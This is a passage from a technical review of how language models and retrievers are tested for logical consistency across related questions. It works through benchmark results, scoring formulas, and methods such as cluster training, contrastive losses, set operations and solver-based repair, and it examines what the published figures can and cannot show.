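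A model may confirm that David Fray is a classical pianist born outside Paris and still leave him off a list of such pianists. If the tester asked for a complete list, the two answers contradict each other. A cluster can catch this contradiction only if it combines a list question with yes-or-no questions about individual candidates.

### Inference with probability words

A model can also score well on average because it tends to give one answer and that answer is often correct on the test. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, from July 2026, checks 29 models for this. Its 14,320 questions are about words such as "probably", "might" and "must". For example, if someone is probably going to a party, it follows that they might go, but not that they certainly will.

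The test asks about valid and invalid inferences, both positively ("Is it true that…?") and negatively ("Is it false that…?"). The correct answer is "yes" for valid inferences asked positively and invalid ones asked negatively, and "no" for the other two types. The researchers average the accuracy of the two types whose answer is "yes", do the same for "no", and take the lower figure:

$$\text{floor} = \min(\text{Acc}_{\text{yes}}, \text{Acc}_{\text{no}})$$

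A model that always answers "yes" has a floor of zero, and random guessing gives 50%. Only nine of the 29 models scored above 50%.

| Model | Valid, positive | Valid, negative | Invalid, positive | Invalid, negative | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.7% | 76.1% | 98.0% | 37.2% | 67.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.4% | 63.6% | 64.8% | 49.1% | 64.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.2% | 76.2% | 87.0% | 24.8% | 57.0% |
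| GPT-5.4-mini | 67.1% | 71.0% | 88.7% | 23.9% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 99.7% | 16.0% | 3.0% | 87.8% | 9.5% |

Qwen3 0.6B answered 54.8% of the questions correctly by saying "yes" to almost all of them. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) describes a similar bias in questions about the order of events, where models answered "before" more often than "after".

The floor is the lower of two averages, so it can overstate worst-case consistency. A model that answers 70% of the "yes" questions and 70% of the "no" questions correctly has a floor of 70%. But if each cluster contains one question of each kind and no cluster contains two errors, the model gets both questions right in only 40% of clusters.

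The published figures set limits on the all-correct rate. If a cluster contains an invalid inference asked both positively and negatively, Claude Opus 4.7 can get both right at most 24.8% of the time, because that is its accuracy on the negative version. It must get both right at least 11.8% of the time, because its error rates on the two versions add up to 88.2%. For valid inferences, the rate must be between 65.4% and 76.2%.

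However, some of the negative questions are ambiguous. "Is it not correct that she might come?" can be an invitation to agree, in which case "yes" means that she might. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 78.5% on questions containing "incorrect" or "invalid", but 17.5% on questions containing "not correct" or "not valid". Every question has a yes-or-no answer, so Sonnet would score 82.5% on the "not" questions if they were scored as invitations to agree. Sonnet may therefore have understood the inference but read the question differently from the test's designers.

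These paired questions supplemented the main test, which has its own questions worded "Does it not follow that…?" That wording caused a similarly sharp drop. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 51% on the group containing those questions and their positive versions, and between 78% and 84% on the other four groups, so the wording partly explains its low floor.

Ambiguous negation can't explain every failure. If we count only the positive questions and take the lower of the two accuracies, Claude Opus 4.7 scores 87%, but 19 of the 29 models still score below 50%. Reasoning was off or at its lowest level in models that allowed it, so models may do better when they reason before answering.

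### Linked questions about a case file

Salla and colleagues' case-file benchmark (April 2026) tests compatibility directly. It has 390 case files, each a set of premises about a situation such as a meeting schedule or a company's access rules. A model receives the premises and about five linked queries. For each query, it decides whether the premises prove a statement ("entailed"), disprove it ("contradicted") or leave it open ("unknown").

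| Type of case | Case files | Average queries per bundle |
|---|---|---|
| Relations between people or things | 120 | 5.2 |
| Times and schedules | 100 | 4.8 |
| Policies and rules | 80 | 5.5 |
| Missing information | 90 | 5.1 |

#### From answers to commitments

A language model translates each answer into a logical commitment. "Entailed" becomes the statement itself, "contradicted" becomes its negation, and "unknown" adds no commitment. The solver then adds these commitments to the premises one at a time and checks whether they can all be true together.

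For example, suppose that Room 1 would be over capacity if meetings A and B overlapped. A model answers that the two meetings can overlap, and later that every overlap respects the room's capacity. The solver finds that these answers cannot both be true under the premises, so it marks the bundle as contradictory. It can also find the fewest answers that would have to change to remove the contradiction. For DeepSeek-R1, this number averaged 1.9 per bundle.

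In a manual check, about 93% of the translations into logic were correct. Salla and colleagues report that the failures were marked "unknown". This rule can hide contradictions, because removing a commitment can only make the remaining statements easier to satisfy, although they argue that it prevents false findings of compatibility.

#### Baseline results

The table shows results when models answered each query separately, without writing out their reasoning. The last column gives the share of five-query bundles that would be entirely correct if errors were independent.

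| Model | Accuracy | Bundles free of contradiction | Entirely correct, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.22 |

DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself or the premises in 44% of bundles, which is a serious problem for anyone who relies on the whole set of answers. Its two scores differ by 24 points, but one is calculated over queries and the other over bundles, so the difference doesn't measure inconsistency.

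Ordinary errors could account for the contradictions. When the premises disprove a statement, answering "entailed" is enough to create a contradiction. If 11% of answers were errors of this kind and occurred at random, 56% of five-query bundles would contain none of them (0.89⁵), which matches DeepSeek-R1's result. DeepSeek-R1 got 20% of its answers wrong, so only about half of its errors would have to be of this kind.

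Salla and colleagues conclude that many of the failures are contradictions between queries. The baseline figures can't establish this, because isolated errors could produce the same figures. To distinguish the two, a tester could check each answer against the premises alone, then count the bundles in which every answer passes but the answers contradict each other.

#### Conflicting details

A second table in the paper gives different baselines for the same models. In that table, DeepSeek-R1 has an accuracy of 0.68 and 0.62 of its bundles are free of contradiction, a gap of 6 points instead of 24. Qwen2.5-72B's figures change in the same way, to 0.65 and 0.58. The second table belongs to a lighter test of eight models, which may explain the change, but a reader can't tell which baseline to use.

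The size of the test is also uncertain. The paper reports 2,450 bundles for 390 case files but describes writing five to eight queries for each file, which would give roughly 2,450 individual queries, not bundles. The test set is 10% of the case files. If the scores come from those 39 files alone, the standard error on a figure of 0.56 is about 8 percentage points, and the differences between the five models could easily be due to chance.

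The paper first describes all the labels as machine-verified, but later explains that a solver checked 50 case files and that the other 340 relied on agreement between human annotators. The solver agreed with the annotators on all 50, which is reassuring, but a few percent of the files could still contain errors.

### Asking which answers are wrong

Two questions are enough to reveal a contradiction. In *Prompt-Reverse Inconsistency*, Ahn and Yin (2025) show a model several candidate answers to a problem and ask which are correct and, separately, which are incorrect. Each candidate should appear on exactly one of the two lists, so this tests whether the model's two answers are compatible.

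In one multiple-choice problem, GPT-4 had to find the largest whole number *n* for which 101*n*² is at most 10,000. The options were 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11, and it correctly chose 9. When asked for the incorrect options, it named 9, 10 and 11, which contradicts its first answer and implies that 7 and 8 are correct.

The score compares the candidates that the model calls correct, *D*, with those left over after it names the incorrect ones, *A* \ *R*:

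$$\text{inconsistency} = 1 - F_1(D,\ A \setminus R)$$

In the example, *D* contains only 9 and the leftover set contains 7 and 8. The two sets share no members, so the inconsistency is 1. The researchers multiply the scores by 100 and average them over three sets of mathematical problems.

| Model | Average inconsistency |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 60.2 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 68.7 |
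| Llama-3.3-70B | 72.9 |
| Falcon-40B | 74.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 79.6 |

A score of 40 doesn't mean GPT-4 contradicted itself on 40% of the problems. Suppose a model correctly picks one of five options and then lists only three of the four incorrect ones. Two options are left over, so F1 is 0.67 and the inconsistency is 0.33. The model has only left out an item, which was the most common mistake in Chen and colleagues' listing tests. A fairer version would ask about each option separately, which would show whether the model understands "incorrect" without requiring a complete list.

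GPT-4's score on each set of problems varied by less than one point across five repeated runs, so chance variation does not explain the shortfall. Replacing "correct" and "incorrect" with other pairs of words usually changed the score by a point or two, though in one case it rose by almost six.

Ahn and Yin also found that more inconsistent models tended to make more errors on CondaQA, the reading test about negation (correlation 0.67). With only six models, this is weak evidence that negation is the cause. All six are now old, and none is a newer reasoning model.

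### Facts and their negations

Cheng and colleagues describe an even simpler contradiction, in which Llama 2 70B answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not. The example comes from research published in 2025 on checking facts against knowledge graphs, databases that store facts as links between entities.

In the main experiments, the researchers gave a model facts from a knowledge graph and asked whether a statement was correct according to them. They then asked about the statement's negation, or about the statement joined to another with "and" or "or". They counted the answers as consistent if the answer to the compound statement followed from the answers to its parts, which is another measure of compatibility.

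For a statement and its negation, the published figures also reveal how often a model got both right. If its two answers are opposite, it is either right on both or wrong on both. If they are the same, exactly one is right. With an accuracy of *a* and a share *c* of consistent pairs, the all-correct rate is therefore

$$a - \frac{1-c}{2}$$

The next table shows this for facts from Freebase, a large knowledge graph. The last column is the correlation between getting the statement right and getting its negation right.

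| Model | Accuracy | Consistent pairs | Both right | Both right if errors were independent | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.76 | About −0.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.59 | About −0.3 |
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.83 | About 0.45 |

Llama 2 70B did worse than chance because nearly all its errors came from giving the same answer to both questions. This is a failure of consistency, like that of the retrieval systems that rank the same document first for a query and its negation. In about a third of the pairs where GPT-4o made any error, it got both questions wrong, which suggests that it sometimes misread the fact but applied the negation correctly.

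GPT-4o was less consistent on longer chains of logic. On one kind of syllogism, its accuracy was 94%, but only 64% of its sets of answers were consistent. Llama 2 13B, by contrast, called nearly every statement true in one set of paired statements, which made it almost perfectly consistent with an accuracy of 25%.

### Which gaps shrink with stronger models

The clearest evidence comes from models of the same family. Faghih and colleagues tested Qwen3 models of several sizes on reworded TruthfulQA questions.

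| Qwen3 model | Average over wordings | Every wording correct | Drop, in points | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 21.3% | 8.5% | 12.8 | 40% |
| 4B | 38.6% | 16.9% | 21.7 | 44% |
| 8B | 49.9% | 31.9% | 18.0 | 64% |
| 14B | 60.8% | 41.2% | 19.6 | 68% |
| 32B | 61.3% | 44.1% | 17.2 | 72% |
| 32B, reasoning on | 80.3% | 69.8% | 10.5 | 87% |

The larger models kept a larger share of their scores, and so did the 32B model when it reasoned before answering. Higher accuracy would raise the share kept even if errors were independent, so this doesn't prove that the models became more consistent for their level of accuracy. The last two rows are also not fully comparable, because the scores cover 388 questions without reasoning but only 275 with it.

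The gap between judging and listing words shrank only slightly with model size, from 0.34 for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to 0.29 for the 72-billion-parameter one, because the models improved at both tasks. Reasoning made a much larger difference, at least when the prompt supplied a rule and a short list of candidates.

General ability poorly predicts a model's worst-case score on questions about probability words. Gemma 4 12B scored 61.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 57.0%, although the ambiguous questions make this comparison hard to interpret. The case-file results can't show a trend either, because the five models' accuracies differ by only 6 points.

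Stable errors are a separate concern because a stronger model can make fewer mistakes and still repeat the ones that remain. Althoubi found this pattern after turning on reasoning in two Qwen3 models. The finance study compares only two models of similar strength, so it can't show whether the share of stable errors rises or falls as models improve.

None of these studies tests whether a recent model can produce long lists from memory when a condition is dropped or negated within a cluster of related questions. This is the largest untested area, and the one RoMQA was built for. The nearest results cover parts of the task, such as listing words that fit a rule or answering yes-or-no questions about negated facts. A current model might do well on both and still list Anne Queffélec, who was born in Paris, when asked for classical pianists who were not born there.

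## What reduces the drop

Researchers have tried training systems on related questions, computing the logic outside the model, and checking answers with a solver. Most studies measured average scores or compatibility, so we often can't tell whether more clusters were entirely correct.

| Approach | Average score | Compatibility | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on whole clusters | Slightly lower | Not measured | Much higher in the open setting, almost unchanged in the closed setting |
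| Training losses that compare related questions | Higher | Not measured | Higher, by no more than the gain in accuracy predicts |
| Penalizing a retriever for breaking logical rules | Slightly higher | Fewer violations | Not measured |
| Combining sub-queries by set operations | Higher than a GPT-4 system's | No violations found | Not measured |
| Repairing contradictions with a solver | Slightly higher | Much higher | Not measured |

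### Training on whole clusters

Zhong and colleagues trained their retrieval-based models on two sets of 2,695 RoMQA questions. One set contained a single question from each cluster, so its questions were unrelated. The other contained whole clusters, so it covered only about a quarter as many topics.

| Setting and measure | Training questions | Per-question | Worst-case | Drop | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
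| Closed, F1 | Unrelated | 56.2 | 28.2 | 28.0 | 50% |
| Closed, F1 | Related | 55.7 | 28.6 | 27.1 | 51% |
| Open, precision at 10 | Unrelated | 27.0 | 1.6 | 25.4 | 6% |
| Open, precision at 10 | Related | 26.3 | 11.7 | 14.6 | 44% |

In the closed setting, the worst-case F1 gain of 0.4 points is too small to count as an improvement, because the same kind of model trained on all the data had a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs. In the open setting, the gain is 10 points, and the corresponding standard deviation is 2.3.

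The open-setting model trained on unrelated questions had an average minimum precision at 10 of 1.6 points across clusters. Precision at 10 moves in steps of 10 points, so at least 84% of clusters had a question for which none of the model's first ten names was correct.

Zhong and colleagues don't explain why related questions helped only in the open setting. One possible reason is that closed-setting training already includes contrasts, since the model learns to reject wrong candidates that satisfy some of the constraints. In the open setting, the model learns only to write out correct lists. Its training shows how a changed constraint changes the list only if the data include both versions of the question.

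More data helped too. With all 11,000 training questions, the worst-case score was 37.9 in the closed setting and 36.0 in the open one. The full training set also consists of whole clusters, so a developer who can use more questions can still keep related ones together.

### Losses that compare related questions

A model can train on a whole cluster and still treat each question separately. Dua, Dasigi and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Instance Bundles for Reading Comprehension*, changed the training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, so that it compares related questions directly. Suppose two questions differ by a word, and *a*₁ is the correct answer to *q*₁ but not to *q*₂. If *s*(*q*, *a*) is the probability the model gives to answer *a* for question *q*, a simple version of the added loss is

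$$L = -\log\frac{s(q_1,a_1)}{s(q_1,a_1)+s(q_2,a_1)}$$

For the earlier pair of questions about which plant genus has more species and which has fewer, the loss is 0.69 if the model gives "Marsilea" a probability of 0.6 for both. If it lowers the probability for the second question to 0.1, the loss falls to 0.15. Ordinary training on the first question would not reward this change, because it uses only the 0.6.

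On ROPES, this method raised the all-correct rate by 12.6 points, but only because accuracy rose. A second method, which lowers the probability of wrong answers, raised the all-correct rate by 3.5 points, exactly the increase expected from its smaller gain in accuracy if errors are independent.

The gains were smaller when Johnson and Marasović tried the comparison loss on CondaQA. Their best version of a 3-billion-parameter model raised the all-correct rate from 56.1% to 58.7% on pairs that change what is negated, and from 60.7% to 63.8% on pairs that remove the negation. The test has about 196 pairs, so these gains amount to five and six pairs.

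### Penalizing broken rules in a retriever

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to search in *LOGICOL*. Their LogiCoL method trains a retriever that, like DPR, represents queries and documents separately and ranks documents by similarity. They used QUEST, a test with queries such as "Orchids of Malaysia but not Thailand" that call for sets of Wikipedia pages. Only 4% of the original queries shared a condition with another query, so the team generated variants with "and", "or" and "not". They then put related queries in the same training batch, the small group of examples a model learns from at each step.

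LogiCoL adds two penalties to the usual training loss. The subset penalty applies when every correct answer to a narrow query *q*₁ must also answer a broader query *q*₂. Summed over all such pairs and all documents *d* in the batch, it is

$$L_S = \sum_{(q_1,q_2)}\sum_d \max\big(\log \mathrm{sim}(q_1,d) - \log \mathrm{sim}(q_2,d) + \gamma,\ 0\big)$$

Here sim is the similarity between a query and a document, and γ is a safety margin. Suppose a page about Anne Queffélec has a similarity of 0.8 to "classical pianists born in Paris" but only 0.5 to "pianists born in Paris". With a margin of 0.2, the penalty is log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2, or 0.67. The penalty is zero once the page's similarity to the broader query is at least 1.22 times its similarity to the narrower one.

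The exclusion penalty applies to pairs of queries that should share no answers, such as "orchids of Malaysia but not Thailand" and "orchids of Thailand". For each query, the method converts the similarities into a probability distribution over the documents in the batch. It then penalizes the model if the two distributions are too alike.

The subset penalty doesn't guarantee that the final lists satisfy the subset rule, because it compares similarities instead of ranks. The Queffélec page could be closer to the broader query than to the narrower one and still rank lower for the broader query, since more pages match it.

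The next table gives the average percentage of correct pages in the top 100 for two retrievers, Contriever and E5. The baseline is the same retriever trained on the original QUEST queries in random batches.

| Type of query | Contriever, baseline | Contriever, LogiCoL | E5, baseline | E5, LogiCoL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One condition | 26.1 | 27.8 | 26.9 | 29.0 |
| Intersection | 21.9 | 26.6 | 22.9 | 27.2 |
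| Negation | 15.7 | 20.4 | 18.9 | 21.5 |
| Union | 13.5 | 12.2 | 13.9 | 13.9 |
| All | 18.2 | 20.7 | 19.8 | 21.9 |

Intersection and negation improved most. Shen and colleagues suggest that union didn't improve because models with ordinary training already treat every connective as "or", which is correct for union queries.

Most of the benefit came from putting related queries in the same training batch. On the original QUEST queries, E5 found 40.0% of the correct pages with ordinary training and 39.9% when the researchers added the new variants in random batches. Mixing groups of related queries with random ones raised this to 41.7%, and adding the two penalties raised it only to 42.1%. With Contriever, the penalties added less than 0.2 points. A developer could therefore get over 80% of the improvement without writing any logical rules into the loss.

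LogiCoL also reduced the rate of logical violations by over 20% for each of the four retrievers that Shen and colleagues tested. They count a violation when the pages that a query excludes rank higher, on average, than its correct pages. This standard is lenient, since a query can pass even if an excluded page ranks first. They don't report a worst-case score, but the variants already form clusters, so anyone with the rankings could calculate one.

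### Combining sub-queries outside the model

A developer can have ordinary code apply logical rules instead of training a model to follow them. Thai, Ardulov and colleagues (2024), in *ACR*, compared the two approaches using the records of 1,436 cancer patients and 113 queries, each asking for the cohort of all patients who meet certain criteria.

One system retrieved the 1,000 most relevant passages, then asked GPT-4 whether each patient mentioned in them belonged in the cohort. Some patients appeared in the results for a narrow query but not in those for a broader one, so at least one set of results was wrong.

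| Broader query | Narrower query | Patients returned for narrower query | Missing from broader query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | Breast cancer with carcinoma | 547 | 22 (4%) |
| Breast cancer | Early-stage breast cancer, surgery other than mastectomy | 298 | 13 (4%) |
| Breast cancer | Breast cancer, chemotherapy other than tamoxifen | 196 | 10 (5%) |
| Breast cancer | Advanced breast cancer with changes in certain genes | 6 | 2 (33%) |
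| Targeted therapy | A TKI, one class of targeted drug | 64 | 24 (38%) |
| Tagrisso, a drug that inhibits EGFR | Tagrisso and another EGFR inhibitor | 25 | 18 (72%) |

The 33% is only two patients out of six. The fixed limit on passages may explain some of the missing patients. The system returned 613 patients for "breast cancer" from at most 1,000 passages, so a patient whose records matched slightly less well could easily be left out. But GPT-4 also wrongly accepted five patients, each of whom appeared under only one of a drug's two names.

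The alternative was Hypercube, a commercial product that extracts facts from every patient's records in advance. It splits each query into parts, finds the patients for each part separately, and combines the results with set operations. The researchers found no violations in the pairs they examined.

#### Why this guarantees compatibility but not correctness

Suppose the system returns a set *A* for "breast cancer" and a set *B* for "changes in certain genes". Whatever the two sets contain,

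$$A\cap B\subseteq A \qquad\text{and}\qquad (A\setminus B)\cap B=\varnothing$$

A patient who meets both conditions must appear in the results for "breast cancer", and no patient can appear both with and without the gene changes. These rules hold for all sets, even if half the patients in *A* don't have breast cancer.

One wrong fact can make several answers wrong without making them contradict each other, as in the earlier example of David Fray's birthplace. Hypercube made this kind of mistake when it recorded too many patients as having died, an error that would affect every query about survival.

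Errors in the parts can also add up. If a system finds 90% of the correct patients for each of three conditions and its omissions are independent, it will find only 73% of those who meet all three (0.9³).

Hypercube's scores show that compatible answers can still be far from correct. Its F1 was 79 for queries with at least 50 correct patients, 52 for those with 10 to 49, and 36 for those with one to nine. The GPT-4 system scored 53, 41 and 26 in the same groups. The two systems differ in how they extract and store facts as well as how they combine them, so we can't tell how much of Hypercube's lead came from the set operations.

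Most of the researchers worked for Mendel AI, which makes Hypercube, and they used its query engine to produce the answer key from facts that clinical experts had extracted. But medical experts also labeled 1,000 query-patient pairs by hand, and all their labels matched the key. This makes a serious bias less likely, although the check covered only 20 of the 113 queries.

The guarantee also requires the system to return the same set for "breast cancer" every time, so a developer who uses a language model for the sub-queries should save each result and reuse it. The system must also know how the terms are related. Set operations alone can't show that everyone on Tagrisso is on an EGFR inhibitor, and Hypercube relies on a medical database for such facts.

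A related shortcut is to combine the sub-queries' numerical representations instead of their results, adding representations for "and" and subtracting them for "not". *Reproducing Complex Set-Compositional Information Retrieval* tested this with the search method SPLADE on LIMIT+, the artificial test with exact answer keys. The share of correct documents in the top 100 fell from 61% to 37%. The two versions scored the same on queries with only one condition, which leave nothing to add or subtract. Subtracting a representation lowers the similarity of excluded documents, while set subtraction removes them.

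### Repairing contradictions with a solver

Salla and colleagues let the model answer the linked queries in their case-file benchmark, then use a repair loop to correct its answers.

1. The model answers a query, and the solver checks the resulting commitment against the premises and earlier commitments, as it does for the compatibility score. If everything can be true together, the loop moves to the next query.
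2. Otherwise, the solver identifies a group of commitments that conflict with each other or with the premises.
3. The model sees the case file, the query and the conflicting commitments, and proposes a repair. It can change its latest answer, weaken the commitment or withdraw an earlier one.
4. The solver checks the repair. If two attempts fail, the loop drops the new commitment and changes the answer to "unknown".

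If several repairs work, the loop chooses the one that withdraws the fewest earlier commitments. This limits disruption but favors earlier answers. The solver can prove that two answers conflict, but it usually can't prove which one is wrong, so an early mistake may lead the model to change a later answer that was right. If an answer conflicts with the premises alone, however, that answer must be wrong.

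The table shows the results for DeepSeek-R1.

| Method | Accuracy | Bundles free of contradiction | Relative running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 0.80 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Written reasoning | 0.84 | 0.60 | 1.16 |
| Majority vote over 20 samples | 0.86 | 0.63 | 2.75 |
| Solver check, no repair | 0.82 | 0.88 | 1.30 |
| Solver check and repair | 0.85 | 0.94 | 1.55 |

The loop removed most of the contradictions, while written reasoning and majority voting removed far fewer. But for all five models in the main test, accuracy with the loop was only one point higher than with written reasoning, and one point lower than with majority voting. A developer who wants more correct answers could get nearly all of the loop's accuracy gain by asking the model to reason before it answers.

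Salla and colleagues don't report how many bundles were entirely correct, but if all bundles are the same size, an accuracy of 0.85 means that at most 85% were. At least 9% of bundles must therefore contain a wrong answer but no contradictions. If errors were independent, only about 44% of five-query bundles would be entirely correct, and about half of all bundles would contain a wrong answer but no contradictions.

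The loop also uses the same translations into logic as the score. If a translation misses something an answer implies, the loop won't repair any contradiction that depends on it, and the score won't count it. Scoring the final answers with separate, human-checked translations would avoid this problem.

#### How "unknown" hides contradictions

If a model gives two conflicting answers, changing one to "unknown" removes the contradiction, because "unknown" doesn't commit the model to any claim. This is true even if the premises settle the question and "unknown" is wrong.

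The version without repair relies on this, since it replaces a conflicting answer with "unknown". Averaged over the five models, that version raised the share of contradiction-free bundles from 0.52 to 0.84, and adding repairs raised it to 0.91.

Salla and colleagues' count of "unknown" answers suggests that the models weren't just abstaining more. In their lighter test, DeepSeek-R1 answered "unknown" 18% of the time without the solver check, 19% with it, and 18% with repairs. The models also used the label more accurately. In the main test, DeepSeek-R1's F1 for "unknown" rose from 0.60 to 0.69 with the check and was 0.66 with repairs, which suggests that many of the new "unknown" answers were right.

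However, the 1-point rise in "unknown" answers is hard to reconcile with the method. In the lighter test, the solver check raised DeepSeek-R1's share of contradiction-free bundles from 62% to 92%. Bundles average 5.1 queries, so if the check fixed each additional bundle by changing at least one answer to "unknown", the share of "unknown" answers should have risen by at least about 6 points (30/5.1). The paper doesn't explain the difference. The count may come from before the check changed any answers, in which case it wouldn't show whether the method works by abstaining.

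A tester can check how much the solver adds by randomly changing as many of the original model's answers to "unknown" as the solver did. If that removes nearly as many contradictions, the solver adds little. It would also help to report how often a change to "unknown" replaced a wrong answer and how often a right one.

### Testing whether a gain is real

A higher all-correct rate may reflect only higher accuracy. In one of Johnson and Marasović's comparisons on CondaQA, a change to the training loss raised the all-correct rate from 43.4% to 44.4%. Accuracy rose from 66.8% to 68.1%, which would have added 1.7 points to the all-correct rate if errors were independent. The new model got more pairs right but was slightly less consistent for its accuracy, with relative consistency falling from 27% to 19%. For scores such as F1, a tester can make the same comparison by calculating each system's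 permutation baseline and checking whether the new system scores further above its baseline than the old one does.

The gain may also come from something simpler than the new method. In *Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT*, Scales, Schärli and Bousquet (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro list the evidence for and against each candidate answer, then judge each candidate again separately. Together with retrieval, these steps raised both F1 and the share of exactly correct lists by 0.16. But a better first prompt also gave most of the benefit of the second judgment. A fair test gives the old system the same extra data, computing time and care with prompts as the new one.

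Scales and colleagues also had to correct the answer key before they could interpret their results. The key counted some correct answers as wrong and included some answers without good evidence. A new method can appear better just by matching the key's errors, so testers should compare the old and new systems on corrected labels.

LogiCoL's gain did not carry over to unfamiliar data. *Reproducing Complex Set-Compositional Information Retrieval* tested it on LIMIT+, where documents are lists of arbitrary likes and general knowledge is little help. LogiCoL found 42% of the correct documents on QUEST but less than 2% on LIMIT+. BM25, which only matches words, found 20% on QUEST and 84% on LIMIT+. The paper concludes that much of the progress on QUEST comes from learned associations between topics, not from following the constraints.

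That conclusion may be right, but LogiCoL's collapse is weak evidence for it. LogiCoL also found less than 2% of the correct documents for queries with a single condition, so it was failing even without "and" or "not". The other retrievers that represent a whole document as one list of numbers also did badly, scoring at most 13% on LIMIT+. A fairer test of how LogiCoL handles logic would use unfamiliar documents on which it can already handle single conditions.

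Questions about single conditions can help test any of these methods. Scales and colleagues broke ten complex questions into 28 simple ones that need no set operations, to separate mistakes about facts from mistakes in combining them. A tester can do the same for each cluster by asking about every condition alone, before and after applying a method. If the worst-case score rises and the answers to the simple questions also improve, the system may just be getting more facts right. If the score rises while those answers stay the same, the system has become better at combining facts.
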